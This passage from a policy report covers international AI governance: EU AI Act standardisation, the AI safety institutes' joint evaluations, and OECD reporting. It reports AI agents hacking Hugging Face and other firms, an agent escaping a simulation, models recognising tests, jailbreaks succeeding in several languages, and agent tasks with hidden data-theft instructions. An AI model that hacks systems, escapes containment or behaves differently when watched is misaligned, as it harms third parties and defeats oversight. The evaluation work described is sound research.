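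The binding rules would cover loss of human control over frontier systems and the misuse of AI for biological, cyber or military harm. They would apply to models trained with at least 10^26 to 10^27 computing operations that also show capabilities well beyond those of earlier models. This computing threshold is 10 to 100 times the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. A UN scientific panel would review the threshold regularly, because better algorithms let developers get more capability from the same computing power.

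Below the binding rules, countries would cooperate voluntarily on test methods, incident reports and mutual recognition. They would keep full control over matters such as data policy and how people may use AI. In return for accepting the binding rules, they would get help adapting open models and sharing regional computing facilities. Stauffacher thinks most governments would otherwise see the rules as a way for the leading countries to keep their advantage. He compares this bargain to the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, and concedes that many developing countries feel the nuclear powers never fully kept their side of that treaty.

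The Basel Committee expects its members to apply its standards to all internationally active banks, and the 8% minimum was more than twenty years old when the surcharge arrived. Regulators could therefore add two percentage points to a ratio that every large bank already calculated. Stauffacher leaves out this important step when he writes that the world "did not harmonize finance" and governed only the systemic tier. AI has no comparable ratio, and although his proposal's threshold depends partly on measured capability, the shared tests needed to measure it belong to the voluntary layer, so governments would have to make progress on that layer first. The proposal also calls for a binding agreement, which the Basel Committee has never had.

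### Whether Basel's advantages carry over to AI

The Basel Committee began in the 1970s with about a dozen rich countries, which made consensus easier. Standard-setting for frontier AI could start with an even smaller group, because few countries have companies that can build the models. That group would have to include both the United States and China, but their rivalry need not prevent technical work, since officials from both countries and from Russia helped produce the 2013 study. A bigger obstacle than rivalry is that many governments have no official with the authority to supervise AI developers and demand their records, as Basel's members already can with banks.

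Banks also lend to each other across borders, so a failure in one country quickly causes losses in others. The central bankers founded the Committee after the collapse of a German bank, Herstatt, left foreign banks unpaid. AI risks cross borders too, as in the hospital example. But governments have not yet shared a loss from AI on the scale of the 2008 financial crisis, and they may disagree about how likely one is.

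Of these conditions, market pressure carries over least well to AI. Investors and other banks can compare capital ratios, and they may charge a weak bank more to borrow. Foreign regulators also look at these ratios, which is one reason Barr gave for adopting the full standard. Buyers of AI services have no similar figure for safety, and much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people who never bought it.

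Competition can also weaken common rules. The EU and Britain delayed the market-risk rules, whose text they had already agreed on, to avoid putting their own banks at a disadvantage. AI developers compete at least as hard, and their governments would be under the same pressure to wait for each other.

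## The European Union's AI Act and the standards written for it

The European Union's AI Act became law in 2024, but most of the technical standards that would show companies how to comply with its rules on high-risk systems are still drafts. Banking works in the opposite order, with regulators agreeing on a standard before each country writes it into law.

### From a legal requirement to a standard

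The Act treats a high-risk AI system, such as a recruitment tool, as a product that must meet requirements before anyone sells or uses it in Europe. Since 1985, EU product laws have stated only "essential requirements" and left the technical details to standards. The AI Act follows this pattern. For example, it requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy but does not define that level.

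Work on the details starts with a formal request from the European Commission. In May 2023 the Commission sent a request to CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are the national standards bodies and electrotechnical committees of 34 countries. It revised the request in 2025 to match the final Act.

JTC 21, a joint committee that CEN and CENELEC set up in 2021, drafts the standards. National standards bodies appoint its experts. Seven European Commission officials attend as observers. They explain the law and comment on drafts but do not write the text or vote, according to the Commission's reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

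When a draft is ready, it goes to a public enquiry, in which the national bodies have 12 weeks to comment and vote. To pass, it needs the support of enough countries, together representing enough of the population. A final vote normally follows.

The Commission then reviews the finished standard against a checklist, which covers, among other things, whether the text leaves room for arbitrary choices and whether other people could reproduce the tests. If the Commission is satisfied, it cites the harmonised standard in the EU's Official Journal. Companies that follow the standard gain the presumption of compliance only after that citation. A company may comply in another way, but it then has to demonstrate its compliance itself.

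That presumption is valuable because most providers of high-risk systems will carry out their own conformity assessment, the check that a product or organisation meets the rules. Among the uses the Act itself lists as high-risk, only some biometric systems need assessment by an outside body.

The Commission can also refuse to cite a standard and write its own "common specifications" instead. After the Commission cites a standard, the European Parliament or a member state can object, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw the citation.

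### What the risk management draft adds

Article 9 of the Act requires a provider to identify the risks of a high-risk system, reduce them, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The article is about a page long, while the draft standard on the subject, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), has about 30 pages of requirements, plus definitions and annexes.

Under the draft, the provider's top management first adopts a policy for deciding which risks are acceptable. The provider turns this policy into criteria, then lists the ways the system could cause harm, in its intended use and in foreseeable misuse. It estimates the probability and severity of each harm and compares the result with its criteria. Where a risk is too high, the provider applies safeguards in a set order of preference, checks that they work and evaluates the remaining risk. It records all of this in a file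 and keeps collecting information after the system goes on sale.

The draft doesn't specify acceptable levels of risk. Suppose two companies each develop a tool that shortlists job applicants, and each tests its tool on 1,000 men and 1,000 equally qualified women. Both tools shortlist 300 men and 240 women, so a woman's chance of selection is 80% of a man's. If the first company requires at least 80% and the second requires at least 90%, only the second has to improve its tool before selling it. Both companies could be following the draft if each had evidence to support its criterion. Discrimination law would still apply to both, and JTC 21's separate standard on bias, which is also unfinished, may narrow the difference.

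The standard leaves the acceptable level of risk open because it has to cover systems as different as exam marking and the control of a water supply, and no single figure would suit them all. The established international standard for medical device risks also leaves acceptable levels to the manufacturer. But the result resembles the second Basel accord, which let banks estimate their own risks, and the EU's code of practice for frontier models, which lets each developer define its own risk tiers. Regulators get a documented judgement from every company but don't know whether the judgements are comparable.

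### Why ISO/IEC 42001 was not enough

ISO and IEC, the global standards bodies, published an international standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, in 2023, before JTC 21 had finished any of this work. It is the best known of the standards from SC 42, their joint subcommittee on AI. By July 2026 SC 42 had published 44 standards and was working on another 48, according to Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities. An accredited auditor can certify that a company's procedures meet ISO/IEC 42001, but not that its products are safe. A separate standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the auditors.

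The Commission decided that ISO/IEC 42001 could not satisfy Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. It cited "foundational differences" in the meaning of risk and the purpose of the management system.

In ISO's management standards, risk broadly means uncertainty about whether an organisation will achieve its objectives. Under the AI Act, it means the chance and severity of harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. For the company with the recruitment tool, unfair rejections are a business risk because they could lead to lawsuits and bad publicity. It might reasonably accept that risk if lawsuits are rare and it has good insurance. Under the Act, the harm to rejected applicants counts even if none of them finds out. Companies that follow ISO/IEC 42001 also assess effects on people, but they have more freedom than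 under the Act to decide how to respond.

A second problem was that ISO/IEC 42001 lets a company select its safeguards from a list. The standards blogger adamleonsmith writes in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that a harmonised standard may not leave such choices to the provider.

JTC 21 therefore wrote its own standard, EN 18286. It is still a management standard, with clauses on staff competence and record-keeping, because Article 17 is about how providers organise their work. Unlike ISO/IEC 42001, though, it aims at compliance with the Act. The draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), explains that "quality" can be understood as meeting all of the Act's requirements for providers. An annex matches its clauses to those of ISO/IEC 42001 so that a company certified to that standard can reuse some of its work.

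Europe's decision to write its own text could raise a question under the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, but the Commission could plausibly rely on the agreement's exception for inappropriate international standards.

### How the United States and China take part

The American and Chinese national standards bodies can both vote in SC 42. The American body runs the subcommittee's secretariat, and China hosted its first plenary meeting in 2018. Neither country has a vote in JTC 21, and their governments have no direct part in its work, though American and Chinese companies with European offices can send experts through a member country's standards body.

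The two committees' work still overlaps. JTC 21 can adopt international standards as European ones, and in early 2026 it was considering adopting ISO/IEC 42001, though it did not intend to give it legal effect under the Act. The committees are also developing ISO/IEC 24970, a standard on system logs, in parallel, with ISO and IEC in the lead. This standard may support part of the Act's record-keeping requirement. If the Commission accepts it, American and Chinese experts will have helped to write a standard that gives legal protection in Europe.

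Countries outside the EU also adopt European standards. Seven of the 34 countries in CEN and CENELEC are outside the EU, including Britain, Switzerland and Türkiye, and all members must adopt a finished European standard as a national one without changing it. Companies in those seven countries will therefore have the same technical text, although this doesn't make the AI Act law there.

SC 42's newer projects may be the most useful for frontier AI. One will set out a framework for evaluating large language models. Another covers the data an AI incident report should contain, and could become the shared reporting format that California, New York and the EU now lack.

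### Why the standards came late

The Commission originally wanted the standards by April 2025, but its revised request moved the deadline to August 2026 (Council of the EU, *Standards in support of AI Act*, 2025). The obligations for many high-risk systems were due to start the same month. Even if JTC 21 had met the second deadline, companies would have had almost no time to apply the standards.

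The size of the task caused part of the delay. JTC 21 works by consensus, which takes longer in such a large and varied committee, as adamleonsmith points out. Standards committees also usually write down what good engineers already do, but for some of the Act's requirements the Commission asked for standards where there was no established state of the art.

The Commission's review of all the drafts in February 2025 also found faults in their level of technical detail and in how they fitted together. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to finish the key standards by the end of 2026 (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). A small group of experts would complete six of the most delayed drafts, and standards could skip a stage before publication. According to the law firm CMS, several committee members warned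 that the measures could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences.

The quality management standard shows how long consensus can take. The Commission requested it in May 2023, but the proposal to start work on it was not approved until October 2024. Its public enquiry began a year later. The draft failed the vote because it lacked the required support by both number of countries and population, and it attracted 1,288 comments, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). The committee scheduled a five-day meeting in London in March 2026 to settle disputed comments. The revised text passed in June, and CEN and CENELEC published it in July, 38 months after the Commission's first request.

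The table shows the latest known stage of the main standards. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft.

| Subject | Article of the Act | Standard | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality management | 17 | EN 18286 | Published in July 2026 |
| Risk management | 9 | prEN 18228 | German public enquiry ended on 11 November 2026 |
| Logging | 12 | prEN 18229-1 | Sent to enquiry in May 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | 15 | prEN 18282 | Sent to enquiry in May 2026 |
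| Transparency and human oversight | 13 and 14 | prEN 18229-2 and 18229-3 | In development in July 2026 |
| Bias and dataset quality | 10 | prEN 18283 and 18284 | In development in July 2026 |
| Conformity assessment | 43 | prEN 18285 | In development in July 2026 |

The risk management standard is very unlikely to appear by the end of 2026, since Germany was still collecting comments in November. Even EN 18286 may not yet have its intended legal effect, because publication alone doesn't create a presumption of compliance. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) calls it the first harmonised standard for the Act, but iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *Artificial intelligence* (2026) still listed it as "Not Harmonized" after the June vote.

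### The Digital Omnibus delay

The EU responded by moving the legal deadline. The Commission proposed a package of changes called the Digital Omnibus in November 2025. In June 2026, according to the software company Lumenova AI, the EU postponed the obligations for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act by 16 months, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. These uses include recruitment and law enforcement. AI systems that are part of already regulated products, such as medical devices, have until August 2028.

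The case for waiting is that, without standards, companies would have had to interpret broad legal terms themselves and risk a fine for getting them wrong. *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025), a study based on interviews with 23 European organisations that develop AI, calls harmonised standards "the cornerstone of efficient EU AI Act compliance". Small companies have the most to gain from standards because they can least afford lawyers to interpret the law for them.

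The delay harms people who deal with these systems in the meantime. A job applicant whom a biased tool rejects in 2027, for example, will not have the protections that the Act originally promised by then. Slow work in private committees also changed the date on which a public law takes effect. The Commission could have relied less on the committees by writing common specifications itself, but it told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so and might issue guidance instead.

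### A separate route for frontier models

The Commission's request covers high-risk systems, so none of these standards deals directly with frontier models. Providers of general-purpose models have had their own obligations under the Act since August 2025. The main guide to meeting them is the voluntary code of practice, whose safety chapter is described in the first section.

Independent experts led the drafting of the code, with comments from companies, researchers and civil society groups. They finished it in less than a year, while JTC 21 took more than three years to publish its first standard for the Act. They could work faster because no national bodies had to vote on the text, and because the code leaves many technical choices to developers.

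Until harmonised standards exist, developers can use the Act's code of practice to show that they comply with the Act, but following the code does not give them the presumption of compliance that harmonised standards would. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, while Meta refused and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

The Commission gained the power to enforce these obligations on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, order a developer to reduce a serious risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million, compared with $3 million for a repeat violation under New York's law.

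These powers may soon be used for the first time. In October 2026, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was looking into incidents in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and three other firms. According to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026), formal investigations of the two developers could open in December.

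Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers disagree about how far the Act reaches. Some argue that its research exemption covers the tests in which the incidents happened, which could give the companies a defence. The exemption does not extend to "testing in real-world conditions", which the Act defines as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. An agent that gets out of a simulation by accident does not clearly fit that definition. If the defence succeeds, the Commission may be unable to act on some dangerous incidents because they occurred before a model's release.

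### Who writes the standards

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence in the EU, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominate AI standard-setting. The Commission replied that companies have essential technical expertise and will be the main users of the standards. It also cited a survey in which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of JTC 21.

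The survey is weaker evidence than the Commission's reply suggests, because only 146 of the 195 eligible participants answered. If just over half of those 146 came from outside industry and the other 49 all worked for companies, about 38% of eligible participants would be from outside industry. Nobody outside the committee can check the actual share, because its online platform shows which national body appointed each expert but not who employs them.

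The number of members is also a poor measure of influence. Drafting a standard takes years of meetings, and a large company can pay staff to attend them all. In slides for a CEN-CENELEC (2026) event, the trade unions complained that only "professional" standardisers can afford to take part. The national bodies hold the votes, and the unions do not have enough experts to send one for each of the 34 countries. The unions have a formal right to give an opinion on a draft, but they described it as having "limited teeth".

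The EU funds some of the weaker participants. The trade union confederation receives an average of €366,000 a year for its work on standards of all kinds, and consumer and environmental groups get more. An association of small businesses leads the JTC 21 working group that drafts the risk and quality standards. Corporate Europe Observatory wants stricter rules, like those for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflicts of interest. The Commission objects that this would exclude every company that sells AI. The Commission could require experts to disclose their employers and clients without excluding anyone.

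### Whether engineers should settle questions of rights

Standards for lifts and toys mostly concern physical safety, but the AI standards also cover fundamental rights. An annex to the risk management draft discusses how to set criteria for acceptable interference with those rights. Critics argue that elected legislators and courts should make such judgements. The European Economic and Social Committee, which advises EU institutions, insists in *A strategic standardisation for a stronger Single Market* that standards must remain technical tools and not regulate workers' rights.

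The Commission points out that it reviews every standard before citing it, and that the Parliament and member states can object afterwards. But these checks come late, when rejecting a text would mean another long delay. The recruitment example also suggests that critics may be worrying about the wrong group. The risk draft requires criteria but sets no level, which leaves much of the judgement to the company selling the product rather than the committee. A committee that set a minimum level would have more power over rights, but everyone could see what it had decided and challenge it.

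### Who can read them

CEN and CENELEC's members sell standards to pay for their work. DIN, Germany's standards body, charges at least €173.40 for a copy of the draft risk standard (*AI Risk Management*, 2026). That is a small expense for a company but a deterrent for a citizen or a small charity that wants to comment. A commenter on adamleonsmith's post about the quality management draft asked whether people outside the process could see the text anywhere.

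In March 2024 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards because they form part of EU law. The Commission accepts that it must disclose a standard once it has cited it, but by then the public has mostly lost the chance to change it. The Commission argues that drafts, minutes and experts' contributions have no legal effect and that releasing them would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests.

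The European Ombudsman pressed the Commission on this point in an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. She noted that the Court had not decided whether the public interest extends to minutes and lists of participants. She closed the case in November without finding maladministration, but she also asked the Commission to make the standards bodies' work on AI more transparent, as the title of her *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) indicates. Her recommendations are not binding, so the Commission can decide how much of the process to open while JTC 21 completes the remaining drafts.

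## The network of AI safety institutes and the search for comparable tests

AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test AI models and study their risks, do most of the work on how to test frontier models. The standards that European committees are writing don't specify how to do this. A network that now has ten members is trying to make such tests comparable, so that a result from London can be interpreted the same way in Tokyo.

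### How the Network began and what it may do

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, governments agreed to cooperate on the science of AI safety, and the Network launched in San Francisco that November. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Paris Declaration, which the next section covers, endorses the Network's work.

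The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission statement* (2024) describes the members as technical organisations with four priorities: research on risks, common practices for testing, shared ways of interpreting the results, and help for countries with less expertise. Members may run joint tests and share results from their own evaluations "as appropriate". The statement doesn't oblige them to share anything or to act on what they find, and it doesn't let the Network demand a model from a developer or block its release. Any such power comes from a member's own government. For example, the European Commission can restrict a model under the AI Act, while the British institute cannot.

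The members met again in San Diego in December 2025 and confirmed a new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development, and announces that Britain will coordinate the group. In the trade press, MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025) noted that the new name omits the word "safety".

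Britain and the United States had already dropped "safety" from the names of their own institutes, now the AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI's parent agency, NIST (2026), wrote that the centre would "advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network's discussions. A name about measurement was probably easier for all ten members to support, though no government has given that as the reason. The emphasis has also shifted, from minimising harm in the 2024 statement to trust and the adoption of AI at the start of the Network's 2026 documents.

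### The UK institute and Inspect

The British institute, which grew out of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, is the network's most prominent member. Marta Granados Hernández, a Google Public Policy Fellow at the think tank CEPA, attributes its prominence to early political support, good funding and staff hired from leading AI companies. The institute has evaluated more than 30 frontier models. OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have agreed to let it test models before release. It was also the only non-American body that Anthropic allowed to judge the safety of Claude Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability.

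Through this access, the institute found more than a dozen weaknesses in GPT-5 that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed them all before releasing the model in 2025. But the institute cannot force a company to hand over a model or fix it. Its influence depends on companies continuing to cooperate, and a company with a worse record would have less reason to cooperate.

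The institute also publishes Inspect, free software for running evaluations. A user chooses a set of tasks, a way of prompting the model, any tools it may use, and a method of scoring. Inspect then runs the test and records each step. Because the code is open, another laboratory can repeat the test or look for mistakes in it. Singapore's institute uses a similar open toolkit, Moonshot. Shared software alone doesn't make results comparable, because users still choose the settings, and the Network's first exercise showed how much those choices can matter.

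### Three institutes test one model

In October and November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. They used three public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems. SQuAD2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes questions that the text doesn't answer, to see whether the model makes something up. Only the American institute ran the third, MMMLU, which covers fourteen languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili.

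The table shows the scores that the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) published for the other two.

| Benchmark | Singapore | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (% correct) | 89.9, then 96.2 after debugging | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| SQuAD2.0 (F1 score, out of 100) | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

The gap on GSM8K came mostly from a technical fault. All three institutes asked the model to write out its reasoning, but they set different limits on the length of its answers and used different code to extract the final number. The model gets no credit if its answer is cut off or if the code fails to find a correct answer. The institutes compared their code and logs, found the cause and made their results consistent.

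The gap on SQuAD2.0 arose because the Americans chose to ask the model to reason step by step and spent extra time refining their instructions, while the other two gave it basic instructions. Debugging cannot remove such a difference, because both scores are correct but measure different things. The British score shows how the model performs with little help, while the American score is closer to the best it can do.

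This difference could determine whether a safety rule applies to a model. If a test of dangerous capability produced these scores, and a rule required extra safeguards at 80 or above, the model would need them according to the American institute but not the other two.

### Ten languages and an unreliable judge

The second exercise, which the members reported in February 2025, tested whether safeguards hold in languages other than English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts from English into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. The prompts were requests for help with violent crime, other crimes, invasions of privacy and breaches of copyright, or attempts to trick the model into ignoring its instructions. Singapore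 ran them on two open models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2. A third model graded the answers, and the institutes' staff then graded them again.

On average, people found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Both models were usually slightly safer in English, with results in other languages within about 10 to 15% of the English ones. The models were weakest at resisting tricks. In Japan's run, these succeeded against one model 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English.

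The automatic judge disagreed with the human graders on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages, and on 18.9% in Japanese. Its most common error was to accept an answer that began with a warning and then gave the harmful information. In one set of 400 Japanese answers, the human graders found 81 unacceptable, and the judge flagged only 41 of those. A laboratory that relied on the judge alone would have reported a failure rate of about 10% instead of 20%.

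The human graders weren't fully consistent either. The models gave similar answers in English and French to a question about disabling copyright protection, but only the French grader thought the answer was detailed enough to be useful to a criminal. One Korean reviewer changed their mind on a second reading. Still, more than 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages came from real differences in what the models wrote.

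Translation changed some of the questions. In a prompt about handwriting, the English word "forge" became the more innocent "copy" in Malay. Another prompt asked for help breaching the copyright on T.S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*. The Canadian graders pointed out that the copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so the request was harmless there.

The members also gave Mistral Large two sets of hacking exercises, with some prompts in Japanese and Korean. Britain ran these after everyone had agreed on the prompts, which saved time later, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). Having one institute run a test prevents the kind of gap that appeared in the pilot, but it doesn't show whether a second laboratory would get the same result. Japan and Australia did repeat the tests in Japanese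 and Mandarin, on slightly different computing set-ups.

This division of labour left some members with little control. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), a study of African evaluation projects, classifies the exercise as "extractive collaboration" for Kenya. Singapore built the tools and ran the models. Kenya graded the Kiswahili answers and wrote that part of the analysis, but had no recorded access to the models. Kenya had a larger role in the next exercise, for which it wrote ten of the fraud tasks.

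### Testing agents

The third exercise moved from chatbots to agents, which act through tools such as email and payment systems. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on two sets of tests. In the first, Singapore gave two models 156 tasks in each of nine languages, using simulated tools. All the tasks concerned fraud or leaks of private information. Some tasks were openly criminal. Others were harmless but involved a file with a hidden instruction to steal data, or contained a trap, such as a password in a list of tweets to post.

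The larger model handled 46% of tasks safely on average and the smaller one 23%. These figures reflect incompetence as well as danger, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless request or, on some tasks, if it couldn't use the tools. About 30% of the harmless tasks in English ended in failures of execution. A clumsy agent could therefore score as less safe than a skilled one even if it never did any harm. The two automatic judges also did worse than automatic judges had with chatbots. Depending on the language, one disagreed with people on 15 to 36% of tasks and the other on 23 to 41%.

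In the second set, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office gave two other models hacking exercises from two benchmarks, Cybench and Intercode. They started from the same settings and varied them one at a time. The choice of benchmark affected the results far more than anything else. The better model solved about two thirds of the Intercode exercises but only a tenth of those in Cybench. Changing the wording of the prompt or removing a single tool had no significant effect, and doubling the amount of text an agent could process hardly helped. Making the output more random lowered one model's score but not the other's.

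This is more encouraging than the pilot, where prompting may have changed a score by almost ten points. If institutes share a starting set-up, some of their remaining differences may not matter much, but two models and two benchmarks are too few to be sure.

A shared set-up can also spread mistakes. The instructions for one Intercode task named the file to open as "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which caused four of one model's ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of faults in the test environment in 40% of one model's failures and 13% of the other's. Every institute that ran the faulty task would get a similar score, and they could all mistake their agreement for evidence that the score was right.

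### What the members agree on

By February 2026 the members had agreed on eight principles, set out in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* by the British institute, UK AISI. Evaluators should decide in advance what a test is for and describe it fully enough for others to repeat it. They should choose whether to measure a model's best performance or its ordinary performance, and adjust the test to match. They should check the records for errors, report each evaluation separately, state how uncertain the results are, and write the main findings in plain language. They should also consider different languages and cultures. Most of these principles follow directly from the joint exercises, and none sets a limit on how dangerous a model may be.

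The members left five questions open. The most important is whether an evaluation needs a "risk model", meaning a theory of how what it measures could lead to real harm. For example, to connect the score of the agent that solved two thirds of Intercode to the hospital break-in from the first section, an evaluator would have to estimate who would use such an agent, which steps they couldn't manage without it, and how often a hospital's defences would stop them.

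Supporters say risk models tie tests to concrete scenarios instead of abstract abilities. But many evaluations don't try to measure risk. A company choosing between two AI models for customer service can compare their scores on a public benchmark without any theory of harm. Risk models also add guesses, and tests built around known scenarios may miss dangers nobody has imagined.

Both sides have a point, but a safety threshold needs some link to harm. Two governments could agree that a model scores 67% on a test and still disagree about whether to allow its release. Banks had the same problem when they agreed on which borrowers were riskier but not on how risky those borrowers were.

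The other four questions are what evaluators should prioritise, what they should publish, how flexible their report templates should be, and how to test whole AI systems and not just the models inside them. Members have since published answers to three of the five, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Singapore wrote about testing systems. Canada argued for openness except where details would help an attacker or spoil the test. France advised evaluators to start with the decision a test will inform and ask what result would change it. That advice comes close to the question of risk models, which none of the three papers addressed directly.

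The Network, now abbreviated NAAIMES, completed its first guidance document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), at a meeting in Seoul that July. The document builds on draft American guidance. Its rule on comparability handles the SQuAD2.0 problem as well as anyone can: every model should be scored the same way, but the prompts may differ if the aim is to find the best each model can do. It also tells evaluators to check automatic scoring against human judgement on a sample of answers.

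The document covers only existing tests that a computer can score. It leaves out agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, studies of how much a model helps people do harm, tests of how a model tends to behave, and the interpretation of results. These areas matter most for the worst dangers. The members plan to work on agents next.

### Who should write the standards

While governments were still planning the Network, *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) compared three groups that could turn the institutes' work into standards. The first would be the 11 original signatories of the Seoul Declaration, mostly rich democracies. The second would be the United States and China, perhaps with the other signatories. The third would be the joint ISO and IEC subcommittee on AI, with the institutes advising their national standards bodies. The table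 gives the paper's ratings, which are judgements rather than measurements.

| Group | Speed of response | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul signatories | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| United States and China | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| Global | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpretability, the study of how models work inside |

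A small group of friendly countries can move fast and agree on how much risk to accept, but China and others may reject the result. A deal between the United States and China would cover the leading developers, and other countries might well copy it, but it would need strong political support. Washington is suspicious of China's role in standards bodies, and China may not want to join a forum full of American allies. The global route already exists and has the broadest membership, but it normally revises a standard only every five years. The paper recommends using all three routes, with the small group passing some of its standards to the global process.

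The Network is close to the first model. Germany and Italy signed the declaration but are not members, while Kenya is a member but was not an original signatory. The Network's record only partly supports the "high" rating for speed. Its first guidance took 20 months, compared with 38 for Europe's first AI Act standard, but the guidance is much less demanding and has no legal force. The Network has not set any safety thresholds, which the paper identified as the task best suited to such a group. According to the paper, most institutes would need wider mandates and more staff to set standards.

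According to CEPA, China now has a safety institute, as do Brazil, Germany and Israel. That removes one practical obstacle to the second model, since American officials would have an obvious Chinese counterpart to talk to.

### Comparing companies' own reports

The G7 has tried a different approach, in which developers describe their own safety work in a common format. In 2023 it adopted the Hiroshima Process code of conduct for advanced AI, and it later asked the OECD to design a voluntary reporting framework for the code. The framework began in February 2025 and drew 25 reports that year. The OECD launched a simpler version in May 2026, and 31 organisations submitted reports between June and September (Rendtorff-Smith, Choi and Russo, 2026, *Inside AI risk management*).

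Each report covers seven themes: identifying risks, managing them and keeping information secure, transparency, governance and incidents, labelling AI-generated content, research, and wider human interests. The first version was harder to compare. Several questions in the new one combine tick boxes with space for an explanation, so a reader can count how many organisations say they follow a practice and see how each one does it.

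A reader can't tell from a ticked box how well the practice works. Two developers might both report that outsiders test their models, when one gives the testers a week and the other gives them three months. Developers may include this detail in the written explanation, but they don't have to. The reports help readers find gaps, such as a common practice that one large developer doesn't mention. Readers can't use them to judge whether one company's model is safer than another's, because that would take a shared test of the kind the Network is still working on.

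### Models that suspect a test

Even a well-designed test may give the wrong result if the model recognises that it is being tested. In the Network's third exercise, one task told the agent to invent an identity and use it to apply for an American social security number. The agent did so, but warned that people should use "such simulations" responsibly. Graders noticed this kind of test awareness at least seven times in the English tests.

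Seah and colleagues attributed much of the suspicion to unrealistic tools, but in some cases, including this one, the agent seemed to grow suspicious without any such clue. Suspicion doesn't prove that a model behaved differently because of it, and testers may not be able to tell whether it did. They would normally look for signs of suspicion in the model's written reasoning, which may leave out some of what affects its answer.

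This makes common tests harder to agree on. If one institute builds a more realistic simulation than another, the same model may behave well in the crude version and badly in the realistic one, and the difference would reflect the simulations more than the model. Standardising the test could make the problem worse, because a model can more easily recognise a test that ten governments run in the same published form than one newly invented by a single laboratory.

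### Benchmarks that wear out

Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve. When nearly every model scores close to the maximum, a benchmark is "saturated" and can no longer distinguish the best models from the others. The Network knew that GSM8K was probably saturated when it used the benchmark in 2024, but this did no harm because the purpose was to compare methods. Llama already scored about 96%, so a new model that made half as many mistakes would gain only two points, roughly the gap that remained between the British and American results after debugging.

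A test can be too hard as well. Two models that each solve about a tenth of Cybench may differ in ways their scores don't show. Governments that write a benchmark into a rule would therefore have to keep replacing it, and each time work out what score on the new test equals the old limit. Evaluators can make replacements less frequent by keeping the questions secret, so that developers don't train on them. But then outsiders can't check the questions for mistakes like the wrong file name in Intercode.

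### The dispute over perplexity

OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about whether perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, could serve as a common yardstick for AI models. A rule based on it might require stronger safeguards once a model's perplexity fell below an agreed level.

A language model gives a probability to each word that could come next. To calculate perplexity, an evaluator takes a real text and looks up the probability that the model gave to each word that actually appeared:

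perplexity = (1 ÷ product of the probabilities)^(1 ÷ number of words).

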